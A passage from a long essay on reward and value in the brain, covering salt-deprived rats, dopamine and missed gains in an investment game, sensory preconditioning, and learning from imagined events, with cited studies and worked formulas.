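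Dayan and Berridge offer two possible reasons why the thirsty rats failed to favour sugar water. One is that the rats' planning system worked out the new value, but the estimate was uncertain because the situation was unfamiliar. A habit, which does not reflect the new situation, would then have controlled their behaviour until a taste removed the uncertainty. The other applies mainly to long training, which may blur an exact prediction, such as a particular flavour, into a vaguer one, such as "tasty food". An animal with a vague prediction could keep working for a food that has since become unpleasant.

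### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes thinks the term "model-based" mixes up two very different things. The cortex learns a model of the world, including that the lever comes before salt. In his view, an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem makes salt good during a shortage. He distinguishes two ways a change in the body can change behaviour.

The first is a learned change in valence. The valence predictor receives signals about the body as well as the world, so it can learn that sugar water is especially good during thirst, but only from experience. Dickinson and Balleine's rats learned this by drinking sugar water while thirsty. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding hunger or thirst to the state an agent learns about does not guarantee the right behaviour the first time it meets a new need.

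The second route works even if the rat has never tasted salt while short of it. The lever produces the same visceral prediction, "salt is coming", before and after the injections. An innate rule in the Steering Subsystem gives this prediction a negative valence when the body has enough salt and a positive one when it is short of salt. The positive valence is an override, the kind of signal that Byrnes counts as reward.

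In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), his first version of this account, Byrnes doubts that the cortex uses the real reward system to evaluate imagined futures. That system takes input from thousands of pain receptors, from hormones and from several brain regions, and he can't see how the brain could run the whole system on an imagined future. A predictor that has learned when salt is coming could instead supply one input that the fixed rule can use.

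To compare the accounts, suppose the lever always predicts brine, so the salt prediction p is 1, and salt need b is 0 in a normal rat and 1 after the injections. Let the innate rule be g(p, b) = p × (1.6b − 1.3). These numbers are illustrative, chosen to match the example with κ = 5.

| How the brain evaluates the lever | Normal rat | Rat in need, first sight of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value alone | −1.3 | −1.3 |
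| Stored value times κ | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Stored value plus log κ | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Looking ahead to the taste of salt | −1.3 | +0.3, if the brain can work out the taste's new value |
| Byrnes's learned valence | −1.3 | −1.3, unless earlier experience carries over |
| Byrnes's fixed rule | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Three of the accounts correctly predict the rats' behavior. Two of those are hard to tell apart, because a cue that partly activates the brain's response to salt is very close to a visceral prediction of salt. In both, an innate mechanism has to supply the cue's new value.

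Millidge and colleagues reach the same answer with another label. In their model, an animal learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and adds them up using its current needs as weights:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Each Vᵢ is the expected future amount of one kind of reward, and mᵢ is its weight, which depends on how much the body currently needs it. In the example, V for salt is 1, and its weight changes from −1.3 to +0.3. They call this model-free because the rat learns how much salt will follow the lever without learning the sequence of events. Byrnes's rule uses the same arithmetic, but the result is a reward instead of a value.

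The salt experiment is good evidence that the brain applies an innate, need-dependent rule to a learned prediction of a particular outcome. It doesn't show whether that rule's output enters the reward term or the value term, because a critic that predicted salt, food and water separately and weighted each prediction by need would also have made the rats approach the lever.

### Could the rats have learned it earlier?

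Byrnes concedes that his first route might explain even the salt experiment. Laboratory rats may sometimes be slightly low on salt, and their feed may taste slightly salty. If so, a rat could learn early in life that salty things are good when it feels a certain way, and later apply that lesson to the brine.

Similarly, when two researchers repeated the sugar-water study with a more dilute solution, the thirsty rats preferred the lever straight away, without having drunk the solution while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

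I think this explanation is less convincing for salt. The rats would have had to generalise from faintly salty feed to brine three times as salty as the sea, despite at least 50 bad experiences with that brine. Dickinson and Balleine's rats didn't generalise from plain water to strong sugar water, which seems a smaller step. Byrnes also prefers the fixed rule, partly because of other experiments.

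Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, without any new pairing of cue and food. This shows that such rapid changes aren't limited to salt. But food experiments can't easily rule out earlier learning, because the rats had probably often tasted food when nearly full, at the end of a meal.

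It is also uncertain how much of such changes is immediate. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* describes dopamine signals that adjusted rapidly, through experience, after rats had eaten their fill of one reward. Millidge and colleagues point out that, in the same data, the response to the lever for that reward was already lower on the first trial, before the lever had delivered any more of it. There could have been an immediate drop followed by learning.

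### How far ahead a bodily prediction reaches

If a fixed rule can make a salt cue attractive, a similar rule should make sugar water attractive to a thirsty rat. Byrnes answers that visceral predictions fade quickly when an outcome is several steps away, while valence predictions extend much further ahead. In the example, if p fell from 1 to 0.1 because the rat had to walk to a tray, the rule would contribute only 0.03, too little to affect which lever the rat pressed. Once the rat was at the flap, p would be higher and the rule would have more effect.

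Byrnes illustrates this with a story Dickinson tells about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth, he gagged. In Byrnes's interpretation, the distant idea of watermelon still had its earlier positive valence but did not noticeably activate the nausea predictor. Gagging then trained the valence predictor to treat watermelon as bad, so he would not have set out the next time.

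In January 2026, Byrnes added that this was too simple, at least for people. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt nausea, a visceral reaction, even at the distant idea of watermelon. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several nausea predictors, some that respond to imagination and some that respond only to real sights and smells, and that the second kind may have trained the first. He still thinks valence predictions generally reach further than visceral ones.

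This correction weakens his explanation of the two rat experiments. If a visceral prediction can learn to respond to a distant idea, Byrnes must also explain why it doesn't respond to the sugar-water lever. He could plausibly say that a rat's predictors can't learn to respond to ideas as distant as a person's can, or that "thirst-quenching" is harder to predict than "salty", but neither explanation follows from the model.

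The rats approached the lever as soon as it appeared, eight seconds before brine would normally have come, which could easily be longer than a walk to a food tray. Byrnes argues that the lever and sound were still there just before the brine, so what the rats learned at the end also applied at the beginning. On this account, a gap or an intervening action matters more than the number of seconds. The rats' licking movements did come mainly near the end of the eight seconds, so at least one bodily prediction may have grown stronger as the usual time for brine approached.

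A 1983 study by Dickinson and a colleague supports Byrnes on this point. They gave rats access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door while the water door opened by itself, and for others it was the other way round. After the experimenters made the rats short of salt, disconnected the lever and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever equally often, whether or not pressing had ever opened the salt door. Rats pressed more when they needed salt, and more if they had tasted more salt during training.

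Byrnes proposes that the cage itself made the rats weakly expect salt, which gave positive valence to whatever they thought of doing, and that the lever was an obvious thing to try. This would also explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats nibbled a lever that had never done anything. If the rats had planned by looking ahead from each action to its result, the two groups would have behaved differently, so the study is evidence against explaining every response to salt need by planning.

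### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Experimenters could test whether the rats had learned from earlier, milder shortages by controlling rats' salt intake from birth. One group would always have enough sodium, so it would never taste salt while short of it. Another would have occasional mild shortages with salty food available. If both groups approached the brine lever equally the first time they saw it while short of sodium, earlier learning would not be needed to explain the behavior. If only the second group approached it, Byrnes's first route would be enough to explain the behavior, and the salt experiment would no longer be evidence for an innate rule acting on a prediction.

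A second experiment could test where the change happens. Byrnes's fixed rule requires the salt prediction in the striatum or amygdala to be about the same before and after the injections, and the difference to appear first in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Experimenters could record from neurons that predict salt, then use light to silence their axons in the hypothalamus while the lever is out. On Byrnes's account, a salt-deprived rat would then stop approaching the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge suggest a similar test of the inputs from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine system. If blocking these inputs kept the lever from becoming attractive, planning in the cortex would be a better explanation, although results from rats without a neocortex suggest that blocking them wouldn't have this effect.

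Neither experiment would show whether the lever produces a reward or only a rise in value. To find out, experimenters could put salt-deprived rats into a distinctive chamber, let the salt lever appear and withdraw several times without any brine, and remove the rats some time later. They would do the same with the third lever in another chamber. If the salt lever only raised value, value would rise by 0.3 when the lever appeared and fall by 0.3 when no brine came. Both changes would happen in the same chamber, so they should cancel, as they did in the lemonade daydream.

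If the expectation of salt produced reward for as long as it lasted, the chamber should end up with a positive value. The experimenters would then restore the rats' sodium through a stomach tube, without letting them taste salt, and let them choose between the two empty chambers. A preference for the salt-lever chamber would be hard to explain by value alone, because the rats would no longer need salt. The experimenters would still have to check that rats learn as much from disappointment as from pleasant surprise, because otherwise the rise and fall in value would not cancel.

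A lack of preference would be harder to interpret. The chamber might remind the rats of brine they no longer wanted, or the reward might depend on changes in the expectation of salt instead of its level. Byrnes proposed that the reward depends on changes in a correction to his 2020 essay, after readers objected that thinking about salt should not be rewarding. A rat would then get a reward when it began to expect salt and a matching penalty when it stopped, as it would if the lever had changed only its estimate of value.

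## Dopamine and the gains people could have made in an investment game

In the salt experiments, the same lever attracted or repelled a rat depending on the state of its body. Similarly, when people play an investment game, the same better-than-expected result seems to come with higher or lower dopamine depending on how much they have bet. Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, measured dopamine in patients who played this game during brain surgery and concluded that it reflects what people could have won as well as what they did win.

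A counterfactual, or fictive, outcome is what another choice would have produced. If someone opens one of two boxes and finds $5, then learns that the other held $50, the $50 is the counterfactual outcome. Unlike an imagined future outcome, it is no longer available, and people in these experiments usually see exactly how large it was.

### One trial of the game

A player starts with $100 and sees a graph of past prices, modelled on a real market such as Wall Street around the crash of 1929. They choose what share of their money to invest, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The next piece of the graph appears about a second later, and the invested money grows or shrinks with the price. Each market lasts for 20 decisions.

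Let b be the bet and r the change in price, both as fractions, so the player's return is br. Suppose the player bets 30% and the price rises by 10%. They gain $3, but they would have gained $10 by betting everything. The fictive error over gains is the difference between the two:

f = r − br = r(1 − b) = 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07

The player has missed $7. The reward prediction error, which is calculated separately, is the return minus the average of the player's earlier returns in the same market, divided by the standard deviation of those earlier returns. If they averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 4%, a 3% return gives a prediction error of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. The trial therefore went better than the player expected, even though the player could have made much more.

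### Missed gains in brain scans

Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, scanned 54 people as they played. Fictive errors strongly predicted how people changed their bets and correlated with activity in brain regions that receive dopamine.

The main region was the lower caudate, part of the striatum. Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers’ brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, found the same response to missed gains there in 31 chronic smokers, scanned once after a night without cigarettes and once after smoking as much as they wanted. They compared the smokers with 31 nonsmokers from the earlier study. After a price rise of a given size, nonsmokers who had gained less tended to bet more next time. Smokers did not, although their caudate responded to missed gains in both scans and ordinary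 prediction errors still influenced their bets.

The scans showed a clear response to missed gains in the smokers' striatum, but it had no detectable effect on their next bet. The presence of this response therefore does not show that it works as a reward, though it could still have influenced something that Chiu and colleagues did not measure.

### Measuring dopamine during surgery

Kishida's 17 patients had Parkinson's disease and were having electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation, which treats the disease's symptoms with electrical pulses. They were 42 to 76 years old, and all but one were men. Before placing the permanent electrode, the surgical team lowered a thin carbon fibre into the caudate or the neighbouring putamen, which is also part of the striatum. The patients then played six markets while awake.

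The method, fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, sweeps the voltage of the fibre up and down ten times a second and records the current. Dopamine near the fibre loses and regains electrons at certain voltages, which changes the shape of the current. Kishida and colleagues estimated the patients' dopamine levels with a statistical model they had trained on recordings from similar fibres in solutions with known amounts of dopamine.

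Averaged over all bets, dopamine did not clearly differ between positive and negative prediction errors, although decades of animal research suggested that it would. But when patients had bet 90% or more, dopamine was higher after positive errors than after negative ones. At bets of 60–80% there was no clear difference, and at 10–50% dopamine was lower after positive errors than after negative ones. These differences appeared within 200 to 400 milliseconds of the new price.

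Kishida and colleagues propose that dopamine combines the ordinary prediction error with a counterfactual one. Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, write the counterfactual term as r(1 − b) for falls as well as rises, and subtract it. After a fall it is negative, because the player could have lost more, so subtracting it raises the total. If we ignore what the player expected and how the errors are scaled, the combination is

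br − r(1 − b) = r(2b − 1)

For a player with $100, it works out as follows.

| Bet | Gain if the price rises 10% | Missed gain | Gain minus missed gain | Same sum if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 | $8 | −$6 | +$6 |
| 50% | $5 | $5 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | $7 | $3 | +$4 | −$4 |
| 100% | $10 | $0 | +$10 | −$10 |

The formula reproduces the reversal, but it puts the crossover at 50%, whereas the patients' dopamine showed no clear difference between 60% and 80%. Counting missed gains a little more than twice as heavily as actual ones would move the crossover to 70%. But if the weight can be chosen freely, the formula could fit a crossover almost anywhere, so the match supports it only modestly.

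The number of trials is also small. *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum* (Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague, 2016) reports 218 trials in the comparison for the largest bets, about 13 per patient. The comparisons pooled trials across patients, so a few people could have strongly influenced the result. All three comparisons excluded prediction errors larger than 0.75 standard deviations, and the one for small bets also excluded trials on which the prediction error and the price went in opposite directions.

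### Scans and dopamine disagree

Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague had two kinds of data from the same game, dopamine measurements from the 17 patients and brain scans from the 54 people in the 2007 study. The scans measure blood oxygen (the BOLD signal). If BOLD in the striatum were a good substitute for dopamine, the two should have changed in the same way.

| Bet | BOLD signal | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
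| 10–50% | Higher after positive errors | Lower after positive errors |
| 60–80% | Higher after positive errors | No clear difference |
| 90–100% | No clear difference | Higher after positive errors |

The two measures did not match at any level of betting when the analysis included only small prediction errors, but they agreed for bets of 90% or more when it included large ones as well. The two groups differed in age and health, which may explain some of the disagreement. But Lohrenz and colleagues cite an experiment in rats in which exciting dopamine neurons raised the BOLD signal in the striatum, and exciting the prefrontal cortex as well weakened this effect. BOLD in the striatum therefore depends on inputs besides dopamine.

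The direction of the fictive signal is also a problem. In the scans, caudate activity rose as people missed larger gains, but on Kishida's account, missing larger gains lowers dopamine. The imaging studies show that striatal activity carries information about missed gains, but they are poor evidence that dopamine delivers that information.

### Regret and the wish to know

Regret is the feeling that goes with missing a better outcome. Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues studied it by asking people to choose between two gambles, drawn as wheels of fortune. Sometimes people saw only the result of their chosen gamble, and sometimes they also saw what the other would have paid. A win could feel bad if the other gamble had won much more. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, were pleased by wins and displeased by losses, but the other gamble's result made little difference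 to them. In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli and colleagues scanned healthy people and found that activity in this region increased with regret. As the experiment went on, people also became more inclined to avoid choices they might regret.

*Fictive Reward Signals in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Hayden, Pearson and Platt, 2009) reported a similar sensitivity in single neurons. After a monkey chose one of several targets, it saw the rewards it would have received from the others. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex responded to these missed rewards in much the same way as to rewards the monkey received. This area has strong connections with the hypothalamus, so a fixed circuit could in principle get information about missed rewards from the anterior cingulate cortex. But because these neurons respond similarly to both kinds of reward, the brain would have to subtract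 the missed reward at a later step to produce Kishida's pattern.

Brain-scanning studies with other games also link the striatum to missed gains. In Büchel, Brassen and colleagues' *Ventral striatal signal changes represent missed opportunities and predict future choice* (2011), people decided when to stop and collect a growing prize that they were increasingly likely to lose. Then they saw the most they could have won. Activity in the lower striatum rose with the amount they had missed, and they took more risk after missing a lot.

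People will even wait to find out what they have missed. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, analysed data from 38 people who pumped up a cartoon balloon for points. If the balloon burst, they got nothing. Afterwards, they could wait up to six extra seconds to learn how far it would have stretched. The limit changed at random, so knowing it didn't help in later rounds, but people still asked to see it 52% of the time after rounds they had won. They felt worse after seeing it, especially when they had missed more points. They also pumped more on the next balloon after a big miss, although they had no reason to.

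The brain activity was inconsistent across regions.

| Region | More active when people chose to look | More active when they had missed more |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate | Yes | Yes |
| Nucleus accumbens | No clear difference | Yes |
| Midbrain dopamine areas | Yes | No clear difference |

There may still have been a difference, since midbrain activity is hard to measure and the trend was in the same direction. But the study gives little support to the idea that midbrain dopamine neurons send the striatum a signal for the size of the missed gain. Activity in the striatum also can't simply stand for reward, because the more people had missed, the more active the nucleus accumbens became and the worse they felt.

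### Explaining the reversal

Dopamine in Kishida's patients seems to reflect more than the money they received, which a critic that predicts only money does not easily explain. When a player gains more than expected, such a critic should produce a positive error whatever the player bet and whatever other bets would have earned. Some other quantity must also affect dopamine, through either reward or value.

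If reward is computed from predictions, as in Byrnes's model, the thought of the missed $7 might raise the predicted level of some bodily reaction that accompanies disappointment, and an innate rule might turn that prediction into negative reward. None of these experiments tests that step. The $3 the player gained is also only a number on a screen, so its appeal must be learned too. A game played for money is therefore poorly suited to separating innate rules from learned values.

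There is some evidence that the effect of a missed gain depends on how people think about it. In a two-player version of the game, described in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, players saw their own result and then their partner's, though the partner's result didn't affect their earnings. The difference between the two results influenced players' next bets and correlated with activity in the striatum when the partner was human, but not when the partner was a computer placing random bets. This could be because people care how they compare with other people, or because they don't expect to learn anything from random bets.

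*Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals* (Gu, Kirk and colleagues, 2013) tested reappraisal, or deliberately thinking about a situation differently. Reappraisal weakened the influence of missed gains on people's bets, but not that of ordinary prediction errors. We would expect both results if missed gains affect people through their thoughts, though neither study measured dopamine.

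A simpler explanation is that people judge their results against a reference point. Suppose the reference is the return on a 50% bet. A player who bets 30% before a 10% rise gains $3 against a reference of $5, so the result counts as −$2. In general, the result counts as br − 0.5r, which is half of r(2b − 1), so dopamine recordings from this game can't distinguish a comparison with the best possible bet from one with a middling bet. A reference bet of 70% would put the crossover where the patients' data suggest it is. Their bets clustered around 50% and at 100%, so their usual bet might not be far from 70%.

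The comparison could also train the choice of actions without involving reward. Someone who bets 20% before a 10% rise has made money, but should have bet more. A signal that trains the actor should therefore discourage the small bet, even though a signal that trains the critic to predict money should be positive. *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which people chose between two options and saw the outcomes of both. It concluded that signals in the striatum were better suited to training a policy than to predicting value. The part of the caudate that responds to missed gains also fits this explanation, because Chiu and colleagues note that other researchers associate it with the actor.

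This last explanation is perhaps the most natural for an investment game, because the graph shows what every bet would have earned, and learning only from the bet one placed would waste the rest of that information. Under this explanation, a counterfactual dopamine signal could be useful for learning without being evidence of how the brain computes reward.

### An opposing system

Montague and colleagues consider several possible sources for the counterfactual signal. The dopamine neurons that signal prediction errors might also signal counterfactual errors, which earlier animal experiments had not been designed to detect. An undiscovered class of dopamine neuron might carry the signal instead. Or it might come from a second system that learns to predict bad outcomes as the dopamine system learns to predict good ones.

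They develop the last idea, with serotonin as the second system's transmitter. Serotonin neurons can take up dopamine and release it from their own endings, so some of the dopamine in the striatum might carry the second system's message. In their model, the change in dopamine is

D = αδᴾ + (1 − α)δᴺ

plus random noise. Here δᴾ is the prediction error for good outcomes, δᴺ is the prediction error for bad ones, and α is the share of dopamine in the first system's endings. If α is 1, dopamine carries only the usual reward prediction error.

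Mixing the two errors isn't enough to explain the reversal. If both concern the player's own money, δᴺ is roughly the negative of δᴾ, and adding them weakens or reverses the dopamine response by the same factor at every bet. The second system must respond to something that does not shrink when the bet does. Montague and colleagues point out that their counterfactual term is equivalent to a separate signal that scales with −r, because

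br − r(1 − b) = 2br − r

The second system could then respond to any fall in the price as a bad outcome, regardless of the player's bet. At small bets, this response would outweigh the response to the player's own return, so dopamine would rise when the price fell. The brain would not need to calculate how a different bet would have turned out, because the seemingly counterfactual signal would partly be a response to the price change itself.

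In *The Protective Action Encoding of Serotonin Transients in the Human Brain*, Moran, Kishida and colleagues (2018) looked for the second system by estimating serotonin from the same kind of recording. They had 16 recordings from 14 patients, 11 of whom had been in the dopamine study. Overall, serotonin rose after negative prediction errors and fell after positive ones, as the opposing-system account predicts. The pattern reversed at bets of up to 50%, making serotonin roughly a mirror image of dopamine.

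The reversal doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, because if serotonin neurons responded to the price alone, serotonin should rise after a fall whatever the size of the bet. But the evidence for the reversal is weak. The difference at small bets appeared at only one time point and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlations between serotonin and the size of the prediction error were about 0.07 in either direction, so they accounted for around half a percent of the variation. Moran and colleagues also report that their new method reproduced the earlier dopamine result, but they checked this on the same 17 recordings, so it is not an independent replication.

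Serotonin was also related to patients' next bets. A rise in serotonin after a high bet went badly tended to come before a lower bet, while a fall after a low bet went badly tended to come before an even lower one. Moran and colleagues suggest that serotonin helps people avoid both large losses and large missed gains. This would give the second system a role in choosing actions, which again does not require it to contribute to reward.

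### Patients and newer recordings

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so an unusual dopamine signal in these patients might be a symptom. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague reply that the patients made decisions normally and that their betting did not differ significantly from the healthy players'. This is less reassuring about their dopamine than about their behaviour, since differently organised brains could produce similar bets.

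This worry applies especially to the opposing-system account. The brain turns L-DOPA, the standard drug for Parkinson's, into dopamine, and the drug can cause serotonin neurons to release dopamine. The patients had stopped their dopamine medication before surgery, but most would have been taking it for years. The mixing that Montague and colleagues propose could therefore occur in these patients but matter little in other people.

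Some newer recordings include people without Parkinson's. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* (2020) studied five patients, three of whom had essential tremor, a movement disorder that does not usually involve the loss of dopamine neurons. *Subsecond fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (2023) found that dopamine in the human striatum can reflect errors in predicting punishment as well as reward. Montague's model predicts that one transmitter can signal both kinds of error, but dopamine neurons could also do this without serotonin. According to the 2025 review *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Batten and colleagues found more dopamine release in the substantia nigra when patients rejected unfair offers from people than when they rejected unfair offers from computers.

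These newer studies did not test missed gains, so the evidence for Kishida's reversal still comes from one group of 17 patients. Repeating the investment game with essential tremor patients would show whether the reversal depends on Parkinson's disease. Letting a computer choose the bet on some trials would help distinguish a signal for learning how to bet from a response to the price itself. On those trials, the learning signal should weaken because the player has made no choice to correct, while the response to price should stay the same.

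## Reward signals for outcomes that were only imagined or inferred

In the investment game, the screen showed players what a different bet would have earned. In other cases, animals have to infer an outcome by combining separate things they have learned, and people can imagine events that never happen. Inferred and imagined outcomes can both affect dopamine or learning, but a critic that assigns value to inferred situations could explain most of the evidence without the thought itself producing any reward. It is harder for this account to explain the pleasure of looking forward to something.

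### A sound that never came with food

Sensory preconditioning tests inference in three stages. An animal first hears sound A just before sound B, with no food. It then learns that B comes with food. Finally, it hears A alone. If it now looks for food, it must have linked the two lessons, because A never came with food.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) trained 14 rats this way, using flavoured milk as the food. As a control, they also played sound C just before sound D, which never came with milk. In the final test, the rats kept their heads in the food cup for longer during A than during C. Sadacca and colleagues also recorded from 52 probable dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. The neurons responded to both A and C, perhaps because the rats hadn't heard them for days, but fired more to A.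 The neurons that best distinguished B from D also tended to be the best at distinguishing A from C.

A critic that only stores values from experience can't explain the stronger response to A. B had no value when the rats heard it after A, so A's stored value should have stayed at zero. If B's value later rises to 10, a critic with a model of the world can predict that B will follow A and, with γ = 0.9, give A a value of 9. This rise in A's value could account for all of the extra firing, without any reward.

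Alternatively, B might have reminded the rats of A while they were drinking the milk, so that A gained value directly. Sadacca and colleagues designed the training to make this unlikely. B always came after A, which made it a poor reminder of A, and the rats then heard B many times without A, which should have weakened any memory linking the two.

### Rats that would not work for the sound

If A has value, or produces reward, rats should be willing to press a lever to hear it. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested this in 22 rats, with sugar pellets as the food. Another 15 rats first learned that B predicted sugar, and then heard A followed by B. In that order, A can gain stored value from B in the ordinary way.

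| Sound | Looked for food when it played | Pressed a lever to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| B, which came with sugar | Yes | Yes |
| A, paired with B after B predicted sugar | Yes | Yes |
| A, paired with B before B predicted sugar | Yes | No |

The last row is evidence that the preconditioned sound, A, had not gained stored value. It is also a problem for the idea that the rats worked out a value for A by looking ahead, and equally a problem for prediction-based reward. If A makes a rat expect sugar, and expecting sugar is rewarding, the rat should learn to press the lever that plays A.

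Byrnes could answer that a prediction of sugar is too weak to produce much reward when it depends on a second sound. But the rats' visits to the food port don't suggest a much weaker expectation, since they preferred A over C about as much as B over D. Unlike in training, each press in the lever tests played only two seconds of sound, and the food port was missing. These differences may have weakened the expectation of food, but rats in the second group pressed for A under the same conditions.

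### Dopamine and errors about worthless things

Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the dopamine response to A might signal an error in predicting what will happen, rather than how good it will be. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for such signals. Rats received drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally, and the flavour sometimes switched without warning. Dopamine neurons fired more after a switch. In the early trials after the change, but not later, the pattern across 30 neurons distinguished the two kinds of switch, although no single neuron clearly did. Scans of the human midbrain gave a similar result when researchers switched equally pleasant sweet and savoury smells.

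Even sounds that have never predicted food can produce this kind of error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in the striatum during all three stages of sensory preconditioning. At first, all four sounds caused dopamine to peak. As the rats learned the pairs, the peaks for B and D shrank faster than those for A and C, which nothing predicted. When the experimenters reversed the order in another group of rats, B and D became unexpected and their peaks returned.

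These findings add a third explanation for a burst of dopamine that follows a thought. Besides responding to reward or a rise in value, the brain may be correcting its model of the world. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) gives causal evidence that dopamine can support such corrections. Briefly exciting dopamine neurons helped rats learn what a cue led to but didn't make them work to get the cue.

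Costa and colleagues also failed to reproduce part of Sadacca's result. In the final test, dopamine release in six control rats was about the same for A as for C, although the rats looked for food more during A. The method may have missed a small difference, and dopamine release doesn't always follow the firing of dopamine neurons. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex did reduce the response to A, so some of that response probably depended on inference. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a review from May 2026, says there is still much controversy about what kinds of information go into the brain's prediction errors.

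The hippocampus, which helps form memories of places and events, seems to supply some of this information. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) damaged it on one side of the brain in nine rats and recorded dopamine neurons on the same side. The rats chose between two wells, and the size or timing of the reward changed without warning between blocks of trials. The damage mostly eliminated the usual dopamine responses to unexpected and missing rewards, but the neurons still responded normally to most of the smells that predicted reward.

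Modelling suggested that the damaged side no longer kept track of which block the rat was in. No smell or sound identifies the block, so the rat has to infer it from recent rewards. This supports the idea that the brain calculates expected value over inferred states, but not that the inference itself is rewarding, since the rewards were real drops of sugar solution.

### Learning from imagined meetings

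A thought can change people's preferences even when no outcome follows. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked participants to list people they liked or disliked and places they knew. The researchers paired 28 places that each participant felt neutral about with 14 liked and 14 disliked people. In a brain scanner, participants imagined meeting each person at the paired place, three times per pair, and then rated the places again.

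Places matched with liked people gained more popularity than places matched with disliked people. The average difference was 0.87 times its standard deviation among the 18 participants in the scanning study, and 0.69 times in a preregistered replication with 30 people. But places matched with disliked people also became more popular, perhaps because thinking about a place makes it more appealing. Neither study included places matched with neutral people, so they can't show whether imagining a disliked person makes a place less appealing than it would otherwise be.

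The clearest brain signal was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Activity there rose with how much participants liked the imagined person, and it predicted how much their liking for the place would change. Activity in the striatum also tracked their liking for the person. Benoit and colleagues suggest that the striatum may pass this information to the prefrontal cortex, but the scans can't establish which way the information travels.

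Learned value could explain these changes without any reward. When someone thinks of a library and then imagines a close friend there, the value estimate rises because the friend already has a high value from real meetings, and some of that rise is credited to the library. The estimate falls again when the scene ends, as in the lemonade daydream, so over many repeats the library should lose the value it gained unless the scene also produces reward. Three imagined meetings are too few to show whether the library would lose that value.

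Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, used many more imagined events. On each of 96 trials, 49 participants chose one of two acquaintances and spent eight seconds imagining a scene with that person, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday or returning their bicycle broken. They then rated how pleasant the imagined event had felt. The scenes were pleasant on 80% of trials for some acquaintances and 30% for others.

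They learned to choose the first kind of acquaintance, and also liked them more afterwards. A simple learning rule fitted their choices best:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current value of the acquaintance, α is the learning rate, and r is 1 if the participant rated the scene as pleasant and 0 if not. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.2, one pleasant scene raises Q to 0.6. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the error, r − Q. A signal lasting the whole eight seconds fitted this activity better than a brief response to the written description, which suggests that imagining the scene contributed to the activity.

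The rule uses the pleasantness of the scene as a reward, but this doesn't show that the brain does. The formula has no separate term for the value of what comes next, so all the pleasure of a birthday greeting counts as r, even if it comes entirely from the value of past greetings. Participants also rarely saw the same scene twice, so the value of a scene had little chance to wear off. A better test would have people imagine the same few scenes dozens of times. If their liking for the acquaintance kept rising, stored value would be a poor explanation, though a fall might only reflect boredom.

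There is some causal evidence that dopamine matters during imagination. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (2009), people imagined future events after taking either L-DOPA or a placebo. Among the events they then chose, they later expected more pleasure from those imagined on L-DOPA. According to the study, this effect concerns predictions of pleasure, not the pleasure of a reward itself. Extra dopamine could raise a value estimate this way even if imagining does not normally produce reward.

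### The pleasure of looking forward

Some people save the best part of a meal for last. If waiting only reduced the value of a reward, they would eat the best part first. Economists explain this with anticipatory utility, the idea that looking forward to something is valuable in itself. In *The value of what's to come* (2020), Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues tested a version of this idea that they had introduced in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016).

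The participants were 39 heterosexual men, and the reward was a photograph of an attractive woman. On each trial, a man saw the chance of a reward, from 5% to 95%, and how long he would wait for the result, from 1 to 40 seconds. He could choose to find out the result immediately or at the end of the wait. His choice did not affect whether or when a photograph appeared.

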